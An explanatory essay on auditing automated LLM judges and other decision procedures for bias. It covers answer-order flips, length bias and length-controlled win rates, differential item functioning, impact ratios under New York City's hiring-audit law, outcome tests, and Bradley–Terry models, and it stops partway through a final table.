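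A judge's accuracy on single verdicts exceeds the share of pairs it gets right in both orders by half its flip rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66 percent of single verdicts but right in both orders on only 43 percent of pairs, so it flipped on about 46 percent of pairs. That flip rate alone implies an error rate of at least 23 percent. The actual error rate was about 34 percent, and the other 11 points came from pairs it got wrong in both orders. The newer Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9 percent of pairs. Its flip rate was between 16 and 20 percent, and its error rate was between 12 and 14 percent.

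These rates are for unusually hard cases, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models found easy. Some of the apparent errors may also not be errors. After human experts checked a sample, the researchers estimated that the added flaw made the design worse in 86 percent of pairs.

When a judge was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the sound design first. A second model read the reasons Opus 4.6 gave for its correct verdicts on such pairs and found that 92 percent of them identified the added flaw. Opus 4.6 could therefore spot the flaw in one order and still prefer the flawed design in the other.

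*BayesJudge* (2026) found that another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, strongly preferred the opposite slot. When comparing summaries, it chose the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, was much closer to balanced, choosing the second slot in both orders on 68 pairs and the first on 38.

A judge's flip rate on one kind of case doesn't reliably predict its flip rate on another. Opus 4.6 flipped on about 46 percent of the tampered experiments, but a few months earlier it had flipped on 3.8 percent of MT-Bench pairs and 2.2 percent of JudgeBench pairs. The research group would need to reverse the answer order in its own written cases to measure its judge's flip rate on them.

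## Length and winning

An answer's length, unlike the slot in which it appears, may be relevant to its quality, because the extra words may make it better or worse.

Suppose the longer speech won 600 of the research group's 1,000 debates, 100 more than an even split. Length and winning could be connected in several ways. A longer speech has room for another argument, which may improve the case and lead the judge to choose it. Abler debaters may find more to say and also argue better, so that ability causes both the length and the win. Or the judge may favor longer speeches regardless of what they say. The log would look the same whether all 100 extra wins came from additional arguments, or 40 came from additional arguments, 30 from abler debaters and 30 from the judge's bias toward length.

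A longer answer can also be worse, because it has more chances to include a mistake. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which verbose answers were often less accurate than concise ones, and other work in which GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

These two effects can cancel each other out. Suppose the longer answer is worse in 60 percent of pairs. A faultless judge would choose the longer answer 40 percent of the time. A biased judge might always be right when the longer answer is better, but wrongly choose the longer answer in one sixth of the other pairs. It would then choose the longer answer correctly in 40 percent of all pairs and wrongly in another 10 percent, for a total of 50 percent. Length and winning would be uncorrelated, even though a tenth of the verdicts were wrong and every mistake favoured the longer answer.

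Auditors commonly measure the effect of length by correlating length with winning in the raw log, comparing long and short answers while holding the contestants fixed, or padding an answer and having it judged again. The table shows the result each method would give in the invented debates if the stated causes were the only ones.

| Cause | Longer speech wins | Longer speech wins between equally able debaters | Effect of padding on win rate |
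|---|---|---|---|
| Longer speeches contain more good arguments | 60% | 60% | none |
| Abler debaters speak longer | 60% | 50% | none |
| The judge rewards length | 60% | 60% | rises |
| Longer speeches contain more mistakes, and the judge rewards length | 50% | 50% | rises |

Only padding separates a judge's taste for length from the merit of longer speeches, and only if the padding itself neither helps nor harms.

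### The raw correlation

A correlation between length and winning measures judge bias only if longer answers are, on average, as good as shorter ones. For each of their 21 judges, Norman and colleagues correlated the verdicts with the difference in length between the two answers in each MT-Bench pair. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. They recommend that people who validate judges stop giving verbosity bias prominence when judges work under standard pairwise instructions. They warn that they tested only one set of instructions, and they measured length effects on only one benchmark.

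The correlations are oddly small. With 2,391 pairs, a judge that ignored length would typically still show a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative, by chance. The 21 results all lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103. The judges read the same pairs, so their results should be similar, but I would be wary of treating such a narrow range as evidence that they ignore length.

The way the study combined the two orders might explain this result. A longer answer that wins in both orders wins once from each slot. If the calculation records the winner by slot but uses the length difference from the original order both times, those two verdicts cancel out. Even a judge that always chose the longer answer would then show zero correlation between length and winning. The paper's definition does not specify which order the lengths follow.

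Zarei and colleagues found a far stronger relation between length and winning in news summaries. Before they equalised the lengths, the longer summary won about 74 percent of decided pairs, and the correlation between the length gap and the verdict was about 0.25. Two of their four judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, were also among the 21 judges, where their correlations on MT-Bench were 0.010 and 0.002. Because the studies share these judges, the difference must come at least partly from the task, the instructions or the calculation.

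Zarei and colleagues then had the models rewrite their summaries until nearly all were within 10 percent of a target length. The longer summary's share of wins fell to 57 percent and the correlation to about 0.16. They attribute most of the original effect to verbosity bias, but cutting a summary also removes content, so the longer drafts may have won because they reported findings that the shorter ones left out. Before the rewriting, 60 percent of GPT-OSS-120b's drafts met the target length, compared with 7 percent of GLM-4.5-Air's. Length was therefore related to which model wrote the summary, and some models may have written better summaries.

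### Holding the contestants fixed

A regression can remove that last difficulty by estimating each contestant's strength along with the effect of length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did this for AlpacaEval, a test in which a model answers 805 instructions and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Norman and colleagues cite this work as the source of their measure, but their measure is a raw correlation, which does not account for the contestants' strength.

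With the baseline's own terms absorbed into the model's, the formula for the probability that the model's answer wins is

*P* = logistic(*θ* + *φ* tanh(*d*/*s*) + *ψγ*)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50 percent. *θ* is the model's strength relative to the baseline. *d* is the length difference, which is divided by *s*, the standard deviation of such differences, to put it on a common scale. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so an extremely long answer has little more effect than a very long one. The coefficient *φ* is the effect of length. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, *γ*, and for how differently the model and the baseline respond to it, *ψ*.

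To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions. Suppose *θ* is −0.2, *φ* is 0.8, the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the difficulty term is zero. The sum is −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.41, which gives a win rate of 60 percent. Without the length term, the sum is −0.2 and the win rate falls to 45 percent, so the model no longer beats the baseline.

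(In practice the regression could not estimate *φ* from such a model. If its answers were always longer by the same amount, strength and length would explain the wins equally well. The lengths have to vary from one instruction to the next.)

The adjustment makes the test harder to game. When the researchers asked a version of GPT-4 to be concise, it won 22.9 percent of comparisons with its own standard answers, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3 percent. After the adjustment, the figures were 41.9 and 51.6 percent. The adjustment also raised the correlation between the test's ranking of models and the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

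Arena voters also favour longer answers, however, so they are not a neutral standard. LMSYS, the organisation behind the Arena, applied a similar regression to the human votes in *Does style matter?* (2024) and found that length mattered far more than formatting, with a coefficient of 0.249 against at most 0.031 for any formatting feature. With length controlled, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 15th. The better match with the Arena suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had rewarded length in ways the voters did not, but it does not show that the adjustment removed only bias.

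### How the adjustment can remove merit

The regression treats *φ* as bias, which assumes that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones on equally difficult instructions. Suppose a model and the baseline are equally good on most medical questions, but on some the model lists six correct causes of a symptom and the baseline lists four. The model's answers to those questions are longer, and it deservedly wins them. The regression attributes those wins to length, and the adjustment removes them. The adjusted figure estimates how the model would do if it wrote no more than the baseline, which might mean listing only four causes.

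Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable mediator", meaning that the model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the verdict, and they want to exclude this effect. Whether it is undesirable depends on what the extra words contain. LMSYS concede that longer answers may also have more substance, giving the example of a model that sets out its reasoning step by step, which can make its answer both longer and better.

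*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) found in controlled experiments that length affects win rates through the amount of information in an answer. That supports the view that some of the effect is deserved, but not all information is useful. For example, adding the history of a dish to its recipe gives the reader more information but doesn't help them cook it.

The adjustment can also inflate the score of a model that gives bad answers. Dubois and colleagues tried to game their own method by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7 percent, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and the adjusted rate rose to 25.9 percent. Adding a penalty on large values of *φ*, which pushes the regression to attribute poor results to the model's weakness first,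 lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw rate.

### Padding an answer

Yang and colleagues padded answers in LLMBar with a fixed, innocuous string. They scored verbosity bias at 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges, but do not give the formula. If the score is the share of verdicts that changed, some of it is random error.

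Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the intended verdict was a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Norman and colleagues also studied all five judges, so the two measures can be compared.

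| Judge | Correlation with length on MT-Bench | Preference for the expanded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the expanded answers, although their correlations on MT-Bench were close to zero. With only 50 pairs, chance could move a score by up to about 0.28 either way, so the other three results are consistent with no preference. Soumik describes Claude Sonnet 4 as preferring concise answers, but its score reflects a difference of six pairs, which chance could produce.

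The two measures can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. On ordinary answers, a judge's preference for length may offset real faults in the longer ones, while expanded copies are meant to have no such faults. But a reader may reasonably prefer the shorter version or find the expanded one clearer, and in either case a tie is the wrong verdict.

Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which one answer had been cut off partway. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88 percent of the time. This shows that they reward length when it adds content, as a fair judge should.

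Some judges favour shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers during training, on school mathematics problems with known solutions. A model from AllenAI chose the correct solution 81.2 percent of the time when it was concise and 56.2 percent when it was verbose. For DeBERTa, an older model, the figures were 49.5 percent when the correct solution was concise and 83.7 percent when it was verbose. A judge that favoured long essays and short calculations could show zero correlation between length and winning over a mixed set of tasks.

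### Using human verdicts to hold quality fixed

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a harder test for their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. They took pairs of answers that people had already judged and had a model shorten the better answer and lengthen the worse one. After this change, 11.2 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 30.5 percent for o4-mini, 41.2 percent for Qwen3-8B and 73.8 percent for Auto-J, a model trained specifically to judge.

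These figures assume that the rewriting did not change the difference in quality between the answers. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check that the better answer was still better, and kept 291 of 500 pairs. But an answer can remain better by a smaller margin, and judges make more mistakes on closer pairs regardless of any preference for length. The check could also have made the test too easy. If Gemini 2.5 Pro favours length, as it did in Soumik's test, it would have rejected some of the pairs in which length was most likely to mislead a judge.

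Counting only the correct verdicts that became wrong also exaggerates bias in a judge whose verdicts change at random. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so many of the changes were not towards the planted bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the figures were 1,087 and 118, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

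Auditors can also use human verdicts to find pairs of equally good answers, without rewriting any. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested models that listen to speech. They converted written chatbot answers to audio and selected pairs that people had rated as ties, in which one answer was at least five tokens longer. Every model preferred the longer answer more often than chance would explain.

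This inference assumes that tied answers are equally good. People may call a tie when one answer is slightly better, and if that answer is usually the longer one, a judge could be right to choose it. But if the human voters themselves favored longer answers, a tie would mean that the longer answer was slightly worse, and the judges' preference for it would be harder to defend.

GPT-4o-Audio's preference for length did little to distort its ranking of systems, which still had a correlation above 0.9 with the human ranking. Manakul and colleagues explain that ties made up only about a fifth of the data and that the preference did not favour any particular system.

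### An improvement hidden by length

A judge's bias toward longer text distorts a comparison more when the change being tested also alters length. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a simulated example. A student has built a tool that writes feedback on practice job interviews, and adds instructions to make the writing plainer. An automated judge scores both versions out of 25 points on 60 interviews. The new version is truly better by 1.5 points, but its feedback is also shorter.

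The judge scores the new version 0.08 points lower on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.15 to 0.98. The student would conclude that the change made no difference.

In the simulation, the judge adds 1.3 points for every standard deviation of length. The old version is about 0.4 standard deviations longer than average and the new one about 0.4 shorter, a difference of 0.8. The apparent improvement should therefore be

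1.5 − 1.3 × 0.8 = 0.46 points

With these settings, the bias removes about two thirds of the improvement, though Arawjo describes it as cancelling the improvement almost exactly. The confidence interval includes 0.46, so chance could account for the remaining third.

Adjusting for length might not recover the right answer. In the simulation, longer feedback also tends to be better, with a correlation of 0.3. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, which the example does not specify. Among pieces of feedback from the same version, the judge's score would then rise by about 2.2 points per standard deviation of length, with 1.3 from the judge's bias toward length and 0.9 from real quality. A regression would attribute all 2.2 points to length and estimate the improvement at 0.46 + 2.2 × 0.8, or about 2.2 points. This is higher than the true 1.5 because the adjustment removes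 some of the old version's real merit along with the bias.

The student instead marks 15 pieces of feedback from each version by hand. The judge's scores agree well with these marks (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the student would have seen no sign of a problem from agreement alone. Using the marks to correct the judge's scores gives an improvement of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

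A padding test could have exposed the problem without any marking. If the student had padded the new feedback to the length of the old and scored it again, the simulated judge would have raised the score by about one point on average, even though the extra words contributed nothing.

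## Unequal results and unequal treatment

An auditor has to compare answers of equal quality to find out whether a judge favours long ones. The same applies when the verdicts favour one group of contestants, such as debaters from one region or answers from one company's models. Educational testers have dealt with this problem for decades. When one group of pupils does badly on an exam question, the testers need to know whether the question is unfair to them or they know less of what it tests.

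Testers therefore distinguish a gap in results from *differential item functioning* (DIF). *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) defines an item, or single test question, as showing DIF when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly.

Suppose the research group's judge also decides 400 debates in which debaters from two regions, North and South, face opponents from elsewhere. Suppose too that the group somehow knows which debaters are strong. Strong debaters win 70 percent of their debates and weak ones 30 percent, whichever region they come from. Strong debaters account for 80 percent of the North's debates but only 20 percent of the South's. The overall win rates are

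North: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 percent

South: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 38 percent

The gap is 24 points, although the judge treats debaters of equal strength alike.

A different log could show equal results even though the judge treats the regions unequally. Suppose strong debaters account for half of the North's debates and 80 percent of the South's. The judge is harder on Southern debaters than on Northern debaters of the same strength, but the South's larger share of strong debaters offsets this, so each region wins half its debates.

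| | Strong debaters' wins | Weak debaters' wins | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal totals, North | 112 of 160 (70%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 124 of 200 (62%) |
| Unequal totals, South | 28 of 40 (70%) | 48 of 160 (30%) | 76 of 200 (38%) |
| Equal totals, North | 70 of 100 (70%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Equal totals, South | 92 of 160 (57.5%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

An auditor who looked only at the totals would suspect the fair judge and clear the unfair one.

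### The Mantel–Haenszel procedure

Testers commonly look for DIF with a procedure that Mantel and Haenszel published in 1959. It sorts people into levels of ability, compares the two groups' odds of success within each level, and combines the comparisons into one odds ratio, α. For the debates, this is

α = Σ (North wins × South losses ÷ debates) / Σ (North losses × South wins ÷ debates)

where each sum runs over the levels of strength. If the judge treats the regions alike at every level, α is 1.

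In the log with unequal totals, the strong debaters contribute 112 × 12 ÷ 200 = 6.72 to the numerator and 48 × 28 ÷ 200 = 6.72 to the denominator. The weak debaters also contribute 6.72 to each, so α is exactly 1. Pooling the strong and weak debaters would have given an odds ratio of (124 × 124)/(76 × 76), or about 2.66.

Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, give the scale on which testers usually report the result:

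MH D-DIF = −2.35 ln(α)

A negative value means that the item favours the reference group, here the North. Testers classify DIF by the size of the value, ignoring its sign. They call it negligible if the value is below 1 or not significantly different from zero, large if it is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1, and intermediate otherwise.

The log with unequal totals scores 0, although the raw odds ratio of 2.66 would have scored −2.30, well into the range for large DIF. In the log with equal totals, α is about 1.72 and the score is −1.28, which indicates intermediate DIF that is not visible in the totals.

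A real audit would need more than two levels of strength. If the North's "strong" debaters were stronger on average than the South's, a fair judge would still give them more wins, and the procedure would report DIF. Maeda and Lu describe a version with ten levels.

### Gaps that change with ability

The South's disadvantage in the log with equal totals is *uniform* DIF, because it multiplies the odds of winning by about the same factor at both levels. In *non-uniform* DIF, the size or direction of the gap depends on ability.

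Suppose a judge that listens to speeches has trouble understanding Southern accents, so its verdicts on Southern debaters are closer to guesses. Among strong debaters, Northerners win 70 percent of the time and Southerners win 60 percent. Among weak debaters, Northerners win 30 percent of the time and Southerners win 40 percent. With 100 debates in each of the four categories, α is exactly 1 and the Mantel–Haenszel procedure would not detect the problem, because the harm to strong Southern debaters cancels the help to weak ones.

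A regression can find it. *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications* (2021) sets out the usual version, which for the debates would be

log-odds of winning = β₀ + β₁ × strength + β₂ × region + β₃ × strength × region

Here β₂ measures uniform DIF and β₃ measures non-uniform DIF. *Using Exact Tests from Algebraic Statistics in Sparse Multi-way Analyses* (2023) describes a two-step test for DIF. The analyst first tests whether a model with no group effect fits the data. If it doesn't, the analyst tests a model with a uniform group effect, and concludes that the DIF is non-uniform if that model doesn't fit either.

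*Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) points out that even a clear finding of DIF does not prove unfairness. The item may draw on a second skill in which the groups differ. *Refining Effect-Size Measures* suggests that testers may reasonably keep such an item if the second skill is part of what the test is meant to measure. Suppose Southern debaters do worse than equally strong Northern ones on rent control because few Southern schools teach economics. Knowing some economics is part of arguing that motion well, so a faultless judge would produce the same gap.

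### Matching contestants before a judge

An auditor can apply this to a judge by treating the judge as the test question and the contestants as the test takers. The research group doesn't know for sure which debaters are strong, but it could estimate their strength from their records in other contests. It would then check whether Southern debaters win less often before its judge than Northern debaters with the same record.

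A short record is a poor basis for matching debaters. In the log with unequal totals, a Northern debater who won both of their two previous debates is very probably strong, because most Northern debaters are. A Southern debater with the same record is more likely than a Northern one to be a weak debater who got lucky. Even with a perfectly fair judge, the Northern debaters with this record would win 68 percent of their next debates and the Southern ones 53 percent. Matching on longer records shrinks this misleading gap.

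The main objection to the method is more serious, because collecting more verdicts doesn't resolve it. If the ability score comes from the same judgments that are under suspicion, the method can't detect a bias that affects all of them equally. The judge in the log with equal totals makes strong Southern debaters win 57.5 percent of the time instead of 70. If the group estimates strength from this judge's other verdicts, it will match these debaters with Northern debaters who also win 57.5 percent of the time, and the gap will disappear.

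Verdicts from other judges solve this only if those judges don't share the bias. Henson and Dorasil's stand-in for team quality, which they built from the results of other debates, has the same limitation.

### Only relative differences show

Bechger and Maris (2015) give the mathematical reason in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*. They use the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. A person of ability 1 facing an item of difficulty 0 has a 73 percent chance of success, and so does a person of ability 3 facing an item of difficulty 2. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves every probability of a correct answer unchanged. The data therefore identify how much harder one item is than another, but not how hard either is in absolute terms.

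If a test is uniformly harder for one group, its results look the same as if that group had less ability, because an analyst can shift the scale separately for each group. Bechger and Maris conclude that differential item functioning (DIF) is a property of pairs of items. The data can show that the difference in difficulty between two items varies across groups, but not which item is responsible.

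Suppose Northern debaters win 50 percent of the time before each of three judges, while Southern debaters win 50 percent before Judge 1 and 62 percent before Judges 2 and 3. The regions may be equally strong, with Judges 2 and 3 favouring the South, or the South may be stronger, with Judge 1 biased against it. We can tell from the log that Judge 1 is harder on the South, relative to the North, than the other two judges are.

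*A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) shows how much can depend on the choice. It uses an invented three-question arithmetic test for pupils at the end of primary school and the start of secondary school. One question is the subtraction 365 − 277, and the others involve the order of operations and adding fractions. Compared with the subtraction, both of the others are easier for secondary pupils than for primary pupils.

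To put the two groups on one scale, the analyst needs an *anchor*, one or more items assumed to be equally difficult for both groups. If the анchor is the two questions that agree with each other, the subtraction question has DIF, and if the anchor is the subtraction question, the other two have DIF. Both analyses fit the data equally well, but with the same pass mark, about half of the second group passes in one analysis and about 10 percent in the other.

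To choose an anchor, many testers assume that only a minority of items have DIF, which would make Judge 1 the biased one. Bechger and Maris reply that this is an opinion no data can confirm or refute. The assumption is especially risky for automated judges, because models trained on similar text may well share a bias.

Statistical methods can make the choice less arbitrary. *Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) uses the Gini index, an economic measure of inequality, to line up the two groups' scales. The index is high when a few items account for most of the difference between the groups. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) avoids naming the anchor items in advance. But if most of the judges share a bias, a method that looks for a few exceptions will flag the fair judges as the exceptions.

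Subject experts can also choose. In the arithmetic example, they might pick the subtraction because it is the only question that both groups should find easy. But experts can miss things. Bechger and colleagues compared 12-year-olds who took an intelligence test on a computer with others who took it on paper. The questions looked exactly the same, yet their relative difficulty differed between the two versions.

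The best way to answer the objection is to measure ability without relying on the suspect judgments. If the contestants are language models, an auditor could compare models that do similarly well on programming tasks that a computer can check. This works only to the extent that skill at those tasks predicts skill at the task being judged.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used human ratings as the outside measure. More than 11,000 people had rated social media comments for hatefulness, and their ratings gave each comment a score. Nine language models then rated 5,990 of the comments. The researchers held the human scores fixed and tested whether each model was stricter or more lenient when a comment targeted a particular group, allowing for how readily that model rated comments as hateful in general. The next section explains this method.

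There were 126 tests, one for each pairing of nine models with 14 target groups, and 82 were significant. Even at a threshold of 10 percent, chance would produce only about 13 significant results. All nine models were more likely than expected to rate comments targeting Muslims as hateful, and most were less likely than expected to rate comments targeting gay people as hateful.

Without the human scores, the models' shared tendency on comments about Muslims would have been hard to see, because those comments would have looked more hateful. But the human scores are not ground truth. Earlier work that Sachdeva and Boudol cited found that people rate comments differently when the target is a group they identify with. The models may be oversensitive to comments about Muslims, or the human raters may have been too tolerant of them.

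### Tests of equal rates

Many audits compare the groups' success rates without trying to measure ability. In the United States, federal agencies generally regard a hiring procedure as having an adverse impact if it selects one group at less than four fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits* that this four-fifths rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many workplace civil rights laws, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

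In the invented debate log with unequal totals, the South's win rate is 61 percent of the North's (38/62), so the fair judge fails the rule. In the log with equal totals, the ratio is 1, so the unfair judge passes.

The rule is better suited to deciding which procedures need a closer look. The federal guidelines behind it also tell employers how to show that a procedure with an adverse impact is job-related and necessary for the business, as the National Law Review explains. Comparing rates also avoids relying on an ability score that may be biased.

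New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit.

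For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers may use the scores differently. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

Impact ratios are unstable for small groups. The city's rules include a sample audit in which a tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, which avoids some unstable figures but leaves those groups without a ratio.

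Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, and 53 percent of them had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found in *Null Compliance* (2024) that 96 percent of 386 ratios in 13 audit reports were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because those 13 reports averaged about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had an independent 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8, about 70 percent of reports would contain at least one low ratio.

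Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. In the city's sample audit, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gave them a ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the true ratio could range from 0.51 (if the tool selected none of them) to 1.27 (if it selected all of them).

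In the real audits, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. If the applicants whose group was unknown had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure was 28 percent.

The law allows test data when there is too little historical data, and some auditors used a random number function to generate scores for made-up applicants. Others pooled data from several employers or kinds of job. Pooling can hide opposite biases, for example if a tool favours men for warehouse work and women for office work. A Stanford study found that tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role, as reported in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026).

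Many employers may never have commissioned an audit. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 percent of the 500 largest American companies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

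A state audit in December 2025 called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city agency responsible has since become more aggressive in general. The law takes its racial and sex categories from a federal form that the EEOC (2026) has proposed to abolish.

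### Later outcomes

Some decisions have results that an auditor can check later, such as whether a bank's borrowers repaid their loans. An *outcome test* compares these results across groups. If borrowers from one group repay more often, the bank may have been lending only to that group's safest applicants, which would suggest that it held that group to a higher standard.

Later outcomes are partial ground truth, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Auditors could apply an outcome test to an automated judge that accepts or rejects code, since some of the accepted code will turn out to have bugs. The research group's debates about rent control have no comparable outcome.

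Even with these outcomes, the comparison can mislead. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) describes an imaginary bank that lends to everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying, regardless of group. Borrowers in the blue group repay 71 percent of the time and those in the red group 64 percent. An outcome test would indicate that the bank was stricter with the blue group, although the bank used the same threshold for both.

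A simpler set of borrowers gives the same figures. Suppose half the blue borrowers have a 90 percent chance of repaying and half have a 52 percent chance, for an average of 71 percent. Half the red borrowers have a 76 percent chance and half have a 52 percent chance, for an average of 64 percent. The riskiest borrowers, who show where the bank sets its cutoff, are equally risky in both groups. The averages differ because the blue group's safest borrowers are safer than the red group's. Economists call this problem *inframarginality*, because the difference comes from people well inside the margin of acceptance.

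Gaebler and Goel propose combining the outcome test with a comparison of approval rates. Their test indicates discrimination only if a group gets fewer loans and repays them more often. In their example, the blue group gets more loans, so the test correctly finds no evidence against the bank.

Gaebler and Goel prove that the combined test is right if one group's share of applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as the chance of repaying rises. Otherwise it can fail. In another of their examples, a lender requires the same 50 percent chance of repaying from both groups. It approves 38 percent of blue applicants and 50 percent of red ones, and the blue borrowers repay more often (67 percent against 62 percent). The test would wrongly indicate discrimination, because more of the blue applicants have very high or very low chances of repaying. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held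 approximately in data on lending, law school applicants, criminal defendants and police stops. When they applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California, it indicated widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

One response to inframarginality is to look only at borderline cases. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) shows that this can also fail, even if the auditor knows the outcomes of those cases perfectly. Its main example is a judge who decides which defendants to release before trial. The judge may consider more than the risk of misconduct, such as whether a defendant would lose their job if jailed. Considerations that the auditor can't see can distort the test even when they are unrelated to race.

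Suppose a judge releases defendants with jobs if their risk of misconduct is at most 30 percent, and those without jobs if it is at most 20 percent. The judge applies this rule to two groups, and at every level of risk, half the defendants in each group have jobs. The borderline cases are defendants with jobs at 30 percent risk and defendants without jobs at 20 percent. If the first group has four times as many people at 30 percent risk as at 20 percent, and the second has four times as many at 20 percent as at 30 percent, the average risk in borderline cases is 28 percent in the first group and 22 percent in the second. An outcome test would indicate that the judge was more lenient towards the first group.

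## Separating the judge from the contestants

Matching sorts contestants into a few levels of ability. An auditor can instead fit a statistical model that gives each contestant a strength score and estimates the effects of side and judge at the same time.

### Paired contests

The simplest version is the Bradley–Terry model that Hua applied to policy debate, in which the odds of winning are the ratio of the two teams' strengths. If θ is the natural logarithm of a contestant's strength, the ratio becomes a difference:

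log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B

For teams of strength 9 and 1, the difference is about 2.2. Adding the same amount to everyone's θ doesn't change any win probability, so the results show only how contestants compare with one another. If A and C never met, they can still be compared through their records against B.

The next term accounts for which side a contestant argues. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), a guide to a free statistics package, uses home advantage in baseball as its example. The home team's term is 0.30, which multiplies its odds of winning by 1.35, so it would win 57.5 percent of games against an equally strong visitor. In debates, the affirmative takes the place of the home team. The evidence for this term comes from contestants who argue both sides. If no team ever switched sides, an analyst could add 0.5 to the side term and subtract 0.5 from the strength of every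 affirmative team without changing any predicted result.

The last term allows judges to differ in how they treat the sides. When A argues the affirmative against B before judge *j*,

log-odds that A wins = θ_A − θ_B + *s* + *u*_j

Here *s* is the side term shared by all judges, and *u*_j is judge *j*'s departure from it. The auditor can estimate *u*_j only if the judges heard the same debates, if debates were assigned to judges at random, or if the contestants' strengths are known from other results. Analysts usually make the *u* terms average zero, because otherwise they could subtract any amount from *s* and add it to every *u*_j without changing any sum *s* + *u*_j.

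The shared term *s* therefore contains the real side advantage plus the judges' average bias. Suppose the research group randomly divides debates between two judges, and the contestants are evenly matched. The affirmative wins 50 percent of the time before Judge 1 and 60 percent before Judge 2. The log-odds are 0 and 0.41, so *s* is about 0.20 and the judges' own terms are −0.20 and +0.20. The judges' actual biases could differ from those last two numbers. The table gives four explanations that fit the verdicts equally well, with positive numbers favouring the affirmative.

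| Affirmative's win rate before a faultless judge | Side advantage | Judge 1's bias | Judge 2's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.61 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | +0.41 |
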